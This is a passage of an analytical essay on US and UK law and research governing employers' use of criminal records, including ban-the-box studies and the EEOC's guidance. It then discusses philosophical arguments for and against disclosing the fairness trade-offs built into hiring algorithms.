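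## Rules on what employers may do with old criminal records

An applicant with a nine-year-old conviction may be a safer hire than a 20-year-old with no record, but still slightly riskier than someone the applicant's age with no record. A risk model can measure that difference, but it can't determine whether it is fair to reject the applicant for a true conviction that they can no longer change.

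### Is it fair to count it?

One view is that the court already decided what the offence deserved, and employers have no authority to add to the sentence by denying a decent job at 50 to someone who served two years for a burglary at 19. Employers can reply that they aren't punishing anyone. A bank that won't let a convicted embezzler handle cash wants to protect its money, and it would do the same if it had learned of the embezzlement without a trial. But this reply works only for employers who treat other risks the same way. If a firm rejects people with old records but hires 20-year-olds who pose a higher risk, it seems to object to the conviction itself, and the rejection starts to look like punishment.

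The burglar might also ask to be treated as an individual. His complaint is weaker than that of the applicant in Phelps's model, who lost marks for what other people did, because he committed the burglary himself. But the forecast is still based on other people with similar records, most of whom are never convicted again. He is also responsible for what he has done since the offence, so an employer who counts the burglary and ignores 20 years of steady work is using the evidence selectively. However, somebody has to judge those 20 years, and a manager who weighs each life as a whole has as much room for bias as any manager choosing "the best worker".

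Others defend forgetting for its own sake. In *Melvin v. Reid* (1931), a California court let a woman sue the makers of a film that used her real name and told of her past as a prostitute and her murder trial, at which she was acquitted. She had long since married and begun a different life. The judges thought society had an interest in letting people leave their past behind, and people do have more reason to reform if doing so can improve their lives. But forgetting can harm people who would want to know about a criminal record. Parents hiring a nanny would want to know about a conviction for child abuse, however old, and would have a grievance against anyone who kept it from them. This is a reason to limit forgetting to certain offences and jobs.

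The main argument for letting employers consider old records is their duty to customers and staff. A transport company, for example, leaves passengers alone with its drivers, and some passengers can't defend themselves. Defenders of the applicant answer that a duty of care doesn't require an employer to eliminate all risk, which would mean hiring nobody. Rejecting the applicant also shifts the risk to other people, and may increase it if steady work makes people less likely to reoffend. But passengers can fairly object that they never agreed to bear that risk on society's behalf.

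None of these arguments supports a lifetime ban from every job or rules out considering a recent conviction that is relevant to the work. They are much less useful for deciding whether an employer may consider a very old, very serious offence when hiring someone to look after vulnerable people.

### Three factors from a railroad case

American courts reached the question through race. In 1970 Buck Green, who was Black, applied for a clerk's job at the Missouri Pacific Railroad in St. Louis. He had been in prison for refusing to serve in the military, and the railroad rejected anyone with a conviction for more than a minor traffic offence. In *Green v. Missouri Pacific* (1975), a federal appeals court held that this policy had an unlawful disparate impact. Two years later the court approved an order that let the railroad consider convictions if it took three things into account:

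- the nature and gravity of the offence
- the time since the conviction or the end of the sentence
- the nature of the job

The factors match the moral arguments fairly well, but they have no weights. An employer who rejects a burglar after 15 years and an employer who hires one after three can both say they considered the time that had passed.

The size of the disparity in *Green* depends on whether one compares exclusion rates or pass rates. The railroad's policy excluded 5.3 percent of Black applicants and 2.2 percent of white applicants, so Black applicants were more than twice as likely to be excluded. But 94.7 percent of Black applicants and 97.8 percent of white applicants passed, which gives a selection ratio of 0.97. The policy would therefore have satisfied the four-fifths rule, which sets a threshold of 0.8.

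### A forty-year-old murder

In 2000, at the age of 55, Douglas El took a job driving disabled passengers in the Philadelphia area. He had a murder conviction from a gang fight at 15 in which another boy died. His employer worked under contract for SEPTA, the regional transport authority, which barred drivers with any conviction for violence, no matter how old. The employer dismissed him when it discovered the conviction.

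In *El v. SEPTA* (2007), the appeals court said that an employer's policy must distinguish accurately between applicants who pose an unacceptable risk and those who don't. A fixed rule can pass this test if the evidence supports it. The judges had reservations about a lifetime ban. But SEPTA had brought experts, including the criminologist Alfred Blumstein, who reported that people with a violent conviction remained more likely to commit violence than people without one, even after many years. El's lawyers brought no expert to contradict this, and El lost without a trial.

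The judges said a jury would have had to decide the matter if an expert had testified that a former offender eventually becomes no more likely to offend than "the average person". El's lawyers could have used Blumstein and Nakamura's New York study, published two years later, to argue that the risk for people with old arrests eventually matches that of the general population. SEPTA's lawyers could have used the same study to argue that it doesn't match the risk for people who have never been arrested. Both arguments would have been right, and the court would have had to choose the comparison group. Neither side had data on people convicted of murder as boys and then followed for four decades.

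The courts have come closest to asking employers for a risk estimate in *El*, a dispute between a transport authority and a driver. The authority won because it had an estimate and the driver did not, as was always likely.

### What a background check may contain

Congress has also limited what employers can learn from companies that sell background reports. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, these companies generally may not report an arrest more than seven years old, but they may report a conviction of any age. Until 1998, the seven-year limit covered convictions too. The limit does not apply to jobs that pay $75,000 a year or more.

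It makes sense to treat arrests and convictions differently because an arrest is only an accusation, and the person may have done nothing. Arrests also depend more directly than convictions on where the police patrol. But an arrest can still predict further arrests, as it did in the New York data, so a firm interested only in prediction would want to use both. The Act gives up some accuracy to protect people whom no court found guilty.

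The Act also requires employers to get applicants' permission for the report and to give them a copy before rejecting them because of it. The copy lets applicants correct mistakes, such as a record that belongs to someone with the same name. The Act sets no rule for how much weight employers give an accurate record, and it doesn't cover employers who look up court records directly. Some states go further. California, for example, bars background companies from reporting most convictions after seven years.

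### Sealing the record

Sealing laws remove a record from public view, usually after some years without another conviction. For a long time, people in most places had to apply to have a record sealed, and few did. J.J. Prescott and Sonja Starr found in *Expungement of Criminal Convictions* (2020) that only 6.5 percent of eligible people in Michigan got their records cleared within five years of becoming eligible. Those who did were earning over 20 percent more within about a year, and they had low reconviction rates. But people may apply to clear a record when they are about to look for a better job, so some of them might have earned more anyway.

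In 2018, Pennsylvania passed the first law to seal records automatically, and other states followed. *Can You Erase the Mark of a Criminal Record?* (2024), by Amanda Agan, Andrew Garin and colleagues, examined several changes that removed existing records, including Pennsylvania's. On average, people's employment and earnings didn't improve, although there was some evidence that more of them found gig work. The researchers suggest that a record does its damage early. Someone who has spent ten years in casual jobs still has a thin résumé after the record is cleared.

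### The 2012 guidance

In April 2012 the EEOC issued national guidance based on the *Green* factors. Its commissioners approved the guidance by four votes to one, with one Republican in favor and one against, according to Littler's *Enforcement Guidance on the Use of Criminal Records in Employment*. The agency warned employers that a blanket ban on applicants with criminal records could violate the Civil Rights Act. It advised them to design a narrower screen around the three factors and then let the people it excluded explain their circumstances. It also told them that an arrest doesn't prove that somebody committed a crime, though an employer may act on the conduct behind the arrest.

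The guidance was never binding law, because the employment part of the Civil Rights Act allows the EEOC to issue binding regulations only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting. Some employers felt bound by it anyway. Texas, whose agencies refuse to hire people with felony convictions for certain jobs, sued over the guidance. In 2019 a federal appeals court ruled that the EEOC had in effect issued a substantive rule, which it had no power to do.

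### The vote to withdraw it

On 28 October 2026 the EEOC's commissioners voted to rescind the guidance with immediate effect. The vote was 2–1, with Kalpana Kotagal dissenting (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). EEOC chair Andrea Lucas said the decision reaffirmed the agency's commitment to enforcing the law within the Constitution and "the limits Congress placed on the EEOC's authority". The EEOC added that employers needn't abandon lawful practices they had adopted in response to the guidance. It did not reinstate the older policy statements that the guidance had replaced, so employers can't rely on those.

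The Texas ruling supports Lucas's point about authority. An employer shouldn't have to guess whether a long official document is advice or law. But the EEOC's lack of authority to issue rules doesn't show that its advice was bad, and the EEOC could have relabelled or shortened the document. A court settled on the three factors 35 years before the EEOC wrote its guidance.

JustLeadershipUSA (2026), an organisation led by formerly incarcerated people, objected that the agency had dropped simple questions about what the offence was, how long ago it happened and whether it matters for the job. It expects Black and Hispanic applicants to be harmed most, and says the vote puts the federal government at odds with states and cities that require employers to judge each case. It also acknowledges that the Civil Rights Act and the court rulings still apply, that applicants can still sue, and that the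 Fair Credit Reporting Act's procedures haven't changed. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *3 Things To Know If EEOC Ditches Criminal History Guidance* likewise said, shortly before the vote, that withdrawing the guidance wouldn't end employers' legal risk.

*Green* still binds the federal courts in seven states, from Arkansas to North Dakota, and *El* binds those in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. State law can be stricter than either. New York requires employers to weigh eight factors, including the applicant's age at the time of the offence and any evidence of rehabilitation. Pennsylvania lets employers consider a conviction only as far as it relates to the applicant's suitability for the job. Bloomberg Law's *Trucking Company, Applicant End Criminal History Bias Suit* (2026) reports the end of a case that a rejected driver brought under the Pennsylvania law.

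So the withdrawal changes the government's advice to employers more than it changes what they are legally allowed to do. The advice still matters, because a small firm without lawyers may have learned about the *Green* factors only from the EEOC.

### EEOC v. Sheetz

The agency had stopped enforcing this part of the law well before it withdrew the guidance. Its last big case concerned Sheetz, a chain of more than 700 convenience stores. Two applicants had complained, and after an eight-year investigation the EEOC sued in April 2024. It alleged that Sheetz refused to hire anyone who failed its criminal background check. WHYY's *Sheetz racial discrimination case is on the chopping block* gives the agency's figures:

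| Applicants | Rejected after the check |
|---|---|
| Black | 14.5% |
| Multiracial | 13.5% |
| Native American | 13% |
| White | 8% |

About 85.5 percent of Black applicants and 92 percent of white applicants passed. With thousands of applicants, a gap of this size is very unlikely to be due to chance, even though the selection ratio of 0.93 looks harmless, as it did in *Green*. Sheetz denied the allegations.

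In March 2025 Judge Stephanie Haines refused to throw out the oldest claims. The next month President Trump issued an order against disparate impact enforcement. On 22 May the EEOC told potential claimants in writing that it was withdrawing "based solely on a Presidential directive", as quoted in Outten & Golden's *Sheetz Job Applicant Moves to Save EEOC Case Over Alleged Discrimination*. On 6 June it asked the court to dismiss its case, but to wait at least 60 days so they could find lawyers.

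Kenni Miller had asked to take over the case the day before. Sheetz had hired him as a shift supervisor in Altoona, Pennsylvania, in 2020 and fired him a month later because of a felony drug conviction. The EEOC supported his right to join the lawsuit, although it no longer wanted to pursue the case itself. Sheetz argued that he didn't belong to the group he wanted to represent, according to Altoona Mirror's *Sheetz asks judge to dismiss lawsuit* (2025). Miller's proposed complaint adds a claim under Pennsylvania's law on criminal records, which doesn't depend on federal policy. In late June, Haines ruled that the EEOC could leave once she had decided on Miller's request. She had not done so by October 2025, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *U.S. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Sheetz, Inc*.

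The EEOC dropped the case without finding that the policy was justified. Under *El*, Sheetz would have had to show that its check separated acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It might have been able to, since shop staff handle cash and some convictions are recent. But the case never reached that stage, so the public knows roughly how many people of each race the check excluded but nothing about what the company gained by excluding them. An earlier case against Target, over automatic rejection of people with records, ended in 2018 with a settlement of more than $3.7 million and a less restrictive policy.

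### Hiding the record

Ban-the-box laws take their name from the box on application forms that applicants tick if they have a record. They rely less on employers' judgment than *Green* does, because they hide the record from employers who are choosing whom to interview. An employer can usually still run a check later and withdraw an offer. Supporters hope that a manager who has met the applicant will be more forgiving. More than 35 states and 150 cities and counties have such laws, though many cover only government jobs.

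Economists worried from the start that employers who couldn't see records would guess who had one. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, and 10 in group A and 30 in group B have a record. If an employer wants nobody with a record and can ask about records, it interviews 90 people from A and 70 from B. If it can't ask, it may try to avoid wasting interviews by seeing only people who are at least 80 percent likely to have no record. It then interviews everybody from A and nobody from B. The 70 people in B without a record lose their interviews, and the 10 in A with a record gain one. In Phelps's formula, the law has made the employer's information less reliable, so the group average counts for more.

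Harry Holzer, Steven Raphael and Michael Stoll found signs of such guessing before these laws spread. In *Perceived Criminality, Criminal Background Checks, and the Racial Hiring Practices of Employers* (2006), employers who checked records were more likely to have hired a Black worker, particularly if they were reluctant to hire people with convictions. But employers chose whether to run checks, so those who did may have differed in other ways.

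### The New Jersey and New York experiment

Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr tested the idea in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018). New Jersey and New York City both banned the box for private employers in 2015. Agan and Starr sent employers there about 15,000 online applications from invented young men, before and after the laws took effect. They randomly gave each applicant a distinctively Black or white name, and either a felony conviction or none.

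Employers who asked about records were 63 percent more likely to call back an applicant without one, so the box harmed people with convictions. The study compared the same companies before and after they removed it. White applicants got 7 percent more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the removal and 43 percent more afterwards. The selection ratio therefore fell from 0.93 to 0.70, from well above the warning line to well below it. Companies that had never had the box provided a check on whether something else had changed at the same time.

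Agan and Starr think employers were using race to guess who had a criminal record, and exaggerating the real difference in conviction rates. If so, the law replaced harsh treatment for past crimes with disparate treatment by race, which is illegal and much harder to prove. The experiment measured only first replies to applications for low-wage jobs in one region, so it doesn't show how many people ended up out of work.

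### Did fewer Black men find jobs?

Jennifer Doleac and Benjamin Hansen looked for that effect in *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"* (2020), using data from 2004 to 2014 from the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of households. Places adopted the laws at different times, so they could compare changes in employment where a law had taken effect with changes where it hadn't. Among Black men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree, the share with jobs fell by 3.4 percentage points, or about 5 percent.

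That is a large effect for a law about application forms, especially since most of the laws in the study covered only public employers. Private firms might have followed the government's example, but it seems unlikely that enough of them did to change employment this much.

Anne Burton and David Wasser rechecked the result in *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* (2024) and found that the original data had recorded some of the laws wrongly. With the errors corrected, the Current Population Survey still showed a similar fall, but the much larger American Community Survey, which Doleac and Hansen had used as a check, no longer showed a significant effect. The larger survey should have detected an effect of the size found in the smaller one. The two estimates differed by more than chance would explain, and Burton and Wasser couldn't find a convincing reason. Robert Kaestner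 and Xufei Wang used more recent data and included laws for private employers in *Ban-the-Box Laws* (2024), and found no systematic effect on young men with little education in any racial group.

These reanalyses don't contradict Agan and Starr. Employers can call back fewer Black applicants without changing total employment if the rejected men find similar jobs elsewhere or if few employers had the box to begin with. Because the experimenters assigned the names at random, there is strong evidence that some employers guess at criminal records from race, but the evidence that the laws put many Black men out of work is now weak.

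It is also unclear how much the laws help people with records. In *Does Banning the Box Help Ex-Offenders Get Jobs?* (2021), Evan Rose used state data on people with convictions to study Seattle's 2013 law and found almost no effect on their employment or earnings. But in *Ban the Box, Convictions, and Public Employment* (2020), Terry-Ann Craigie found that the laws raised the chance that someone with a conviction held a government job by about 30 percent. These findings could both be right, since a government office may overlook a record once it has met the applicant, while a private firm that runs a check later may only be postponing the rejection.

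### Hiding a fact or limiting its weight

Another option for a firm with a screening system is to let the program see the record but fix how much it counts. The program might subtract ten points for a conviction in the past year and two fewer for each further year without another, so that after five years it subtracts nothing. It might also ignore offences that have no bearing on the job. Such a rule expresses the *Green* test in numbers. A manager who claims to have considered how long ago the offence was is hard to contradict, but anyone who sees the rule can ask why the firm chose five years.

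The employer also has less reason to guess, because it knows which applicants have no recent record. Sealing old convictions partly shares this advantage. In the invented example, suppose that half of the records in each group are more than seven years old. The table shows how likely an applicant who appears to have no record is to have one.

| What the employer can see | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
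| Every record | 0% | 0% |
| Records from the past seven years | 5% | 18% |
| No records | 10% | 30% |

Sealing leaves a gap between the groups, so some employers may still guess who has a record. But it hides only old records, and an employer who understood the risk figures would have little reason to care about those. Banning the box also hides recent records, such as a robbery from last year.

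Deleting criminal records from a hiring program's data can cause the same problem as hiding them from a manager, because the program may instead rely on a proxy, such as a two-year gap in employment. It would then also give lower scores to people who had stopped working because they were ill or caring for a parent.

Fixing a weight has drawbacks. The firm has to collect the record, and anyone who sees it may hold it against the applicant whatever the program does. A number can also make a harsh rule look scientific. A deduction of 50 points for 20 years is a clear policy, but it excludes nearly everyone with a conviction. Applicants need someone other than the firm to limit the number, or at least to demand evidence for it, as the court did in *El*.

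Britain has set the time limit by law since 1974. In England and Wales, a prison sentence of between one and four years now generally becomes "spent" four years after it ends, if the person isn't convicted again. Most employers may not reject someone because of a spent conviction, though some jobs, such as work with children, are exempt. The limits depend on the length of the sentence rather than on measured risk, so they are probably too long for some people and too short for others. But a person leaving prison can look up when the conviction will stop counting, which they couldn't do if each manager decided how much the passage of time mattered.

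## Arguments for and against exposing the conflict

Britain's law on spent convictions publicly sets how long an offence may count against an applicant. A screening system could make a firm's other choices just as clear, including how much profit it will give up to hire fairly. Whether firms should reveal these choices is a separate question. Philosophers have debated openness for more than two centuries, but mostly the openness of rulers and judges.

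### Principles that work only in secret

Immanuel Kant wrote in 1795 that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is "incompatible with publicity". Suppose a shop claims to treat all applicants equally but hires only white sales staff because its customers prefer them. This policy fails Kant's test because it works only in secret. If the shop announced it, rejected applicants would sue and some customers would go elsewhere.

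The result of the publicity test depends on whether anyone can punish the shop. Before the 1960s, many American employers printed racial requirements in their job advertisements and lost nothing by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) makes a similar objection about rulers. Kant accepted that a ruler with enough power could openly threaten rebels with death, which implies that the stronger a despot is, the more of his principles will pass. The test also rejects legitimate secrets, such as the answers to a firm's honesty test or the date of a police raid. The shop could also pass by describing its policy more generally, as hiring whoever sells the most.

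The legal philosopher David Luban suggested fixing this by holding the failure against a principle only if the people who would make it fail have good moral grounds. Rejected applicants who sue the shop have such grounds, while applicants who would memorise the answers to an honesty test don't. This gives sensible results, but they now depend mostly on the moral grounds. A firm's secrecy is a reason to look harder at its policy, but it doesn't prove that the policy is unjust.

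A ruler can apply Kant's test in his head without publishing anything, although *Making the Ideal Real* finds in Kant a further moral duty not to keep one's principles secret. The philosopher John Rawls came closer to requiring actual openness. He thought principles of justice should be known to all and clear enough to follow, and that people should be able to check whether others follow them. Rawls was writing about a society's basic institutions. If employers had to meet the same standard, "keep the selection ratio above 0.8" would pass, but "hire the best worker regardless of race" would fail because nobody can check whether a manager followed it.

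The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that justice sometimes requires only an honest effort. In wartime Britain, people expected one another to make sacrifices, though nobody could have said exactly how large. A manager might try just as honestly to be fair without calculating any ratio. Rawls's defenders can answer that an honest effort is enough when it requires little sacrifice, but that people who give up a lot may reasonably want to know that others are doing the same. In the example of the six swaps, a firm may not care what its rivals do if it loses $18,000, but it will if it loses $360,000.

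### Who should set the price

Better engineering can't tell a firm whether to accept the trade that Kleinberg and colleagues imagined, a 1 percent gain in productivity for a 10 percent cut in minority hires. The democratic argument for making the firm reveal its choice goes like this:

1. How much profit firms must give up for fairness affects everyone who competes for work.
2. In a democracy, people who answer to the public should decide such questions.
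3. They can't decide sensibly if only firms know what fairness costs.

Without disclosure, a personnel office sets the price of fairness, often without realising it.

A firm can reply that the public has already decided, through the Civil Rights Act. Since 1991 the Act has required a practice with a disparate impact to be "job related" and "consistent with business necessity", but it doesn't specify how large a loss a firm must face before a practice counts as necessary. Legislators disagreed so much about what the requirement meant that they barred courts from consulting any record of their debate on it except one short memorandum. If dropping a test would lower a firm's productivity by 1 percent, somebody still has to decide whether the test is necessary.

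The second premise also has limits. Where most customers prefer white staff, most voters may too, and they might decide that fairness isn't worth any money. Anti-discrimination law exists partly to stop majorities from making that choice. An employer can't defend racial disparate treatment by showing that it is profitable, so nobody needs to know how profitable it is. The democratic argument is stronger for disparate impact, where the law already weighs a firm's needs against the harm to applicants.

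### Conflicts that people can split

The economist Albert Hirschman thought conflict could help hold a society together. His essay *Social Conflicts as Pillars of Democratic Market Society* (2013), first published in 1994, praises bargaining and tension as ways to experiment and reach compromises. In his view, people don't need shared loyalties before they enter politics, because they acquire them by working through one conflict after another. This works best when the conflict is about how much each side gets, as it often is in a market society, because each side can give way a little and try again later.

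A screening system can make a hiring dispute easier to settle by shifting it from whether a firm is prejudiced to how long a conviction should count against an applicant. If the firm wants ten years and a group representing people with criminal records wants four, they can agree to try six.

Hirschman recognised that some conflicts are harder to divide than others. Dubiel's *Cultivated Conflicts* similarly contrasts labour struggles, which the two sides learned to conduct peacefully in public, with irreconcilable conflicts over identity. Hiring discrimination involves both money and identity. *Theorizing democratic conflicts beyond agonism* (August and Westphal, 2024) criticises theorists who praise conflict without studying how it develops. Taking sides can give people an identity and an emotional stake in democracy, but it can also turn opponents into enemies.

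In the American argument over disparate impact, a selection ratio gives people who already want to settle a number they can easily bargain over. But the 2025 executive order treats pressure to balance a workforce by race as discrimination in itself, and people who believe that have no reason to accept a ratio of 0.7 as a compromise.

### Agreeing without saying why

Coyle and Weller had suggested that stating objectives may expose hidden trade-offs. In an article for Brookings, Coyle explains why exposing them could do harm. During the pandemic, governments had to decide which businesses should get emergency loans. Officials who wanted to save jobs and officials who wanted the money back could agree on who qualified without settling which aim mattered more. Coyle argues that automating the decision requires an objective, so the officials would have to choose between their aims, and their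 agreement might collapse.

The same could happen in a firm. Suppose it interviews anyone with two years of sales experience. The sales director likes the rule because experienced people sell more, the personnel department likes it because they stay longer, and the lawyers like it because a court will understand it. If the firm builds a program to choose whom to interview, the three may disagree over whether it should predict sales or length of service.

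Firms don't have to choose an outcome for a hiring program to predict, because only programs that learn from data need one. A program can instead apply the two-year rule, and anyone with the applications can still calculate the selection ratio. The firm would lose the benefit of prediction, but it could keep its compromise.

Leaving aims unstated also has a drawback, because people may miss a solution that gives each side more of what it wants. Kleinberg and colleagues cite an estimate that New York judges could use an algorithm to jail 42 percent fewer people before trial with no increase in crime. Most of the benefit would go to Black and Hispanic defendants, who make up about nine-tenths of the inmates. Coyle worries that such a program might still refuse bail to a higher proportion of minority defendants. Both could be right, since the number of minority defendants in jail can fall while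 their share of the inmates rises. People would then face an uncomfortable decision about whether they care more about the number or the share, but fewer people would be in jail in the meantime.

Sunstein gave a broader defence of this sort of compromise 25 years before he co-wrote the case for inspecting algorithms. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), he observed that judges who disagree about justice or liberty can often agree on who should win a case and on a modest reason for it, which he called an incompletely theorized agreement. His example is the commission that wrote sentencing guidelines for the US federal courts. Its members couldn't agree on how to rank crimes by seriousness and had no evidence of exactly how much each punishment would deter, so they based the guidelines mainly on average past sentences.

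Sunstein thinks such agreements help people with different beliefs live together. The losers in a case "lose a decision, but not the world", because the court hasn't rejected their deepest convictions and they may win next time. Judges also have too little time to settle every philosophical question, and a society that leaves some of those questions open can change its mind later.

This seems to contradict the 2019 paper, in which Kleinberg and colleagues write that algorithms will "force us to make more explicit judgments about underlying principles". Most of the contradiction disappears because people can state or accept a number without settling the principle behind it. They can accept the four-fifths rule even if they disagree about the purpose of disparate impact law. Likewise, a firm can publish its cutoff without having a theory of justice.

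But Sunstein also describes agreements in which people accept a vague principle and leave others to work out what it requires. "Business necessity" is a good example. A firm that builds a screening system to comply with it has to decide how much lost productivity makes a practice necessary, which removes the vagueness that made agreement possible. Still, someone would have had to fill in that detail anyway, and exposure lets the people who agreed to the principle see how it was done.

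Sunstein's reservations weaken the case for leaving hiring alone. He admits that the commission's averages may have preserved judges' ignorance or prejudice, and a firm's past hiring decisions may be no better a guide. He also makes an exception for beliefs that deny people's basic dignity, which courts may challenge openly. That exception covers a firm that avoids hiring black staff to please its customers.

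### Choices a society would rather not see

Sometimes people conceal a choice because every open way of making it would offend their values. The legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt studied such choices in their 1978 book *Tragic Choices*. Most of their examples come from medical technology, according to Kirkus Reviews. If a hospital has too few kidney machines, a society that calls every life priceless must still let somebody die. It can protect its belief by giving the decision to something like a jury, which decides case by case and gives no reasons. On this argument, hiding the choice is better than stating a price for a life if the belief does enough good.

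Managers' discretion similarly lets people believe both that everyone has a fair chance of being hired and that firms may choose whoever suits them. But few rejections are a matter of life and death, and governments can help create jobs or compensate people who can't find one. Unlike a juror, a hiring manager has a stake in the decision, because the manager works for the firm that profits from it. Calabresi and Bobbitt themselves included honesty among the values that concealment damages. Concealment also works only if nobody counts the outcomes, and researchers have been counting callbacks for decades.

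In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), the philosopher John Danaher uses "tragic" more broadly, for any choice between moral obligations that can't all be met and where none clearly outweighs the rest. He grants that algorithms can make these conflicts harder to ignore. But people who must make such choices suffer guilt and often unfair blame, and he assumes that present machines don't suffer. He therefore thinks people should sometimes hand a tragic choice to a machine, and that its designers might deliberately leave the trade-off obscure.

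Hiding the conflict in an obscure program has some appeal when a small charity has one job and two equally deserving applicants. It has much less when a firm wants to please prejudiced customers, because the law already settles which side should win. The program would let that firm escape blame it deserves, a danger Danaher discusses as "agency laundering". He answers that people should first decide openly whether a choice is really tragic and whether to delegate it. This concedes much of the case for exposure, since the firm would have to disclose the conflict before it could hide the details.

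### Useful hypocrisy

*The Market and the Forum* (Elster, 1986) compares three views of politics. One treats politics as a compromise between fixed private interests, and the other two deny that political behaviour is private. Elster later described a benefit of conducting politics in public, which he called the civilising force of hypocrisy. A politician with an audience can't easily say "this makes me richer" and has to give a reason that sounds impartial. They then look opportunistic if they drop that reason when it becomes inconvenient, and they may even come to believe it.

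This supports making firms defend their hiring in public, but it also suggests that exposing too much is dangerous. A firm that promises equal opportunity while caring only about sales has to keep the promise sometimes to remain believable. If its stored objective proves that it cared only about sales, it might drop the pretence and say that every firm does the same. Applicants would then lose whatever protection the pretence had given them.

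However, hypocrisy can restrain people only if their audience notices the inconsistency. A manager can justify hiring men by citing education when a man has more of it and experience when a man has more of that, and no applicant sees both decisions. A written objective makes the inconsistency visible, so the firm's promise should be harder to break.

The evidence for Elster's mechanism is mixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Daniel Naurin's research on industry lobbyists in the European Union, who appealed to their own interests more in public than in private. Openness can also make people stubborn or timid. James Madison thought the men who drafted the US Constitution would have felt bound to defend their first opinions if they had committed themselves publicly at the start. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that central bank advisers were less likely to voice dissent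 when their discussions were public.

Elster concluded that constitution-makers should discuss drafts in private committees and then debate them in public. A firm could similarly let its staff compare possible objectives in private and then publish the one it chose, with its reasons. It should still keep the drafts, because a court may later want to know which alternatives it rejected.

### Who gains from silence

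Most defences of leaving the conflict unstated describe a compromise among people who took part in it, but rejected applicants had no part in it. In the example of the two-year rule, the sales director, the personnel department and the lawyers all get something they want. A woman who left work after 18 months to look after a child was not consulted and gets nothing. She may never learn that the rule exists, whereas the losers in Sunstein's courtroom know that they have lost and can try again with another case.

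Silence about hiring criteria also benefits prejudiced customers, who get the staff they prefer without having to ask. But it can protect vulnerable applicants too. A manager may quietly hire a burglar three years after his conviction, although the firm would never dare to publish a three-year rule. If the firm had to publish a rule, it might choose seven years to avoid complaints, and the manager could no longer hire him.

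A more serious worry is that publishing an acceptable trade-off between productivity and minority hiring may make discrimination respectable. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought some acts were harmless only while they were rare. He believed celibacy would stay rare even if everyone approved of it, because most people want to marry, but that general approval of lying would weaken the feeling that keeps most people honest. The feeling against discrimination may be equally fragile. If a regulator announced that a 1 percent gain in productivity justified a 10 percent cut in minority hires, firms that had never considered such a trade might begin to make it. Psychologists have studied how people react to "taboo trade-offs" of this kind.

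Sidgwick concluded that some moral exceptions should stay secret. Brad Hooker argues against this in *Publicity in morality* (2010), holding that moral rules must be ones people can teach openly and use to justify themselves to others. A secret exception in hiring fails this requirement because the firm can't use it to justify a rejection to the person it rejected. Sidgwick's worry about consequences remains, but Hooker's requirement suggests publishing the figure together with the rule on whether firms may act on it. A figure of $18,000 will mostly embarrass a firm that refuses to make the six swaps, while a figure of $360,000 may sound like an excuse unless someone with authority has said it is a valid reason to refuse.

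### Regulator, court, applicant or everyone

A firm can reveal its objective and results to a regulator or a court without publishing them on its website. Similarly, governments sometimes delay a disclosure or limit it to certain people under freedom of information laws, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The table gives a rough judgment of how strongly some common objections apply to each audience, assuming that regulators and courts protect confidential material.

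| Objection | Regulator | Court | Rejected applicant | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants could learn to game the system | Weak | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| Rivals could copy it | Weak | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
| A published price could look like permission | Weak | Moderate | Weak | Strong |
| Other applicants' private details could leak | Weak | Weak | Moderate | Strong |

Under the third objection, exposing the conflict to a court carries a moderate risk because judgments are usually public. If a judge accepts a 1 percent loss as a good defence, other firms will read the ruling.

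Coyle's objection doesn't fit in the table. The sales director and the personnel department have to agree on what a program should predict before anyone outside the firm sees it, so secrecy would not preserve their compromise. Hiding their decision from the public could prevent a wider political quarrel, but that is no reason to hide it from a regulator.

Disclosing only to a regulator, a court or the applicant also has weaknesses. A regulator may drop an issue when the government changes, as the EEOC did with disparate impact. A court can't examine a program until somebody sues, and few people sue over a program they have never heard of. An applicant who learns why the firm rejected her still can't tell whether it treats other women the same way. These audiences work better together. If the firm tells an applicant that a program scored her application and what the program was built to predict,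 she has some idea whether to complain, and a court or regulator can then examine the program and the other applicants' results.

Arguments about the secret ballot help show what should stay private. John Stuart Mill wanted people to vote openly because their votes affect others, including those who cannot vote. Jeremy Bentham usually preferred secrecy because openness can expose voters to pressure from powerful people with interests of their own. Both arguments support openness for firms, whose choices affect applicants who have no say in them. Bentham's concern also supports secrecy for applicants, since publishing their convictions or illnesses would give other employers more reasons to reject them.

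The democratic argument requires the public to know about the tradeoff, but not to see the program itself. To judge whether 1 percent of productivity is too much to ask, voters need to know roughly how much productivity fairer hiring would take from an industry and how many people it would help. A regulator could publish those totals without naming any firm or revealing how its programs work.

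## How people and firms respond to exposure

The democratic argument depends on people acting when they learn about a bias, or about what must be given up to remove it. Hardly any evidence on this comes from hiring. Researchers don't seem to have checked whether the companies they graded by name in 2024 now treat applicants differently, and New York City's audit law gives them little data because most employers publish nothing. The better evidence comes from other fields, such as basketball.

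### Basketball referees

In May 2007 The New York Times reported on its front page that referees in the National Basketball Association (NBA) favoured players of their own race. The economists Joseph Price and Justin Wolfers had found that players received about 4 percent more fouls from crews of the other race than from crews of their own. Television and talk radio covered the story, and star players commented on it.

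In *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias*, Pope, Price and Wolfers (2014) compared the four seasons before the coverage with the four after it. White players receive more fouls on average, partly because they play different roles, so the researchers looked at whether the difference depended on who was refereeing. The table shows how many more fouls white players received than black players per 48 minutes played.

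| White referees in the crew | 2003–2006 seasons | 2007–2010 seasons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

Before the coverage, the difference shrank as the number of white referees rose, but afterwards the crew's racial makeup hardly mattered. After adjusting for individual players and referees, the researchers estimated the bias at 0.23 fouls before the coverage and almost exactly zero after it. The estimate is imprecise, and the true change could plausibly be anywhere from zero to almost half a foul. Two of the three researchers were also assessing the effect of their own earlier study.

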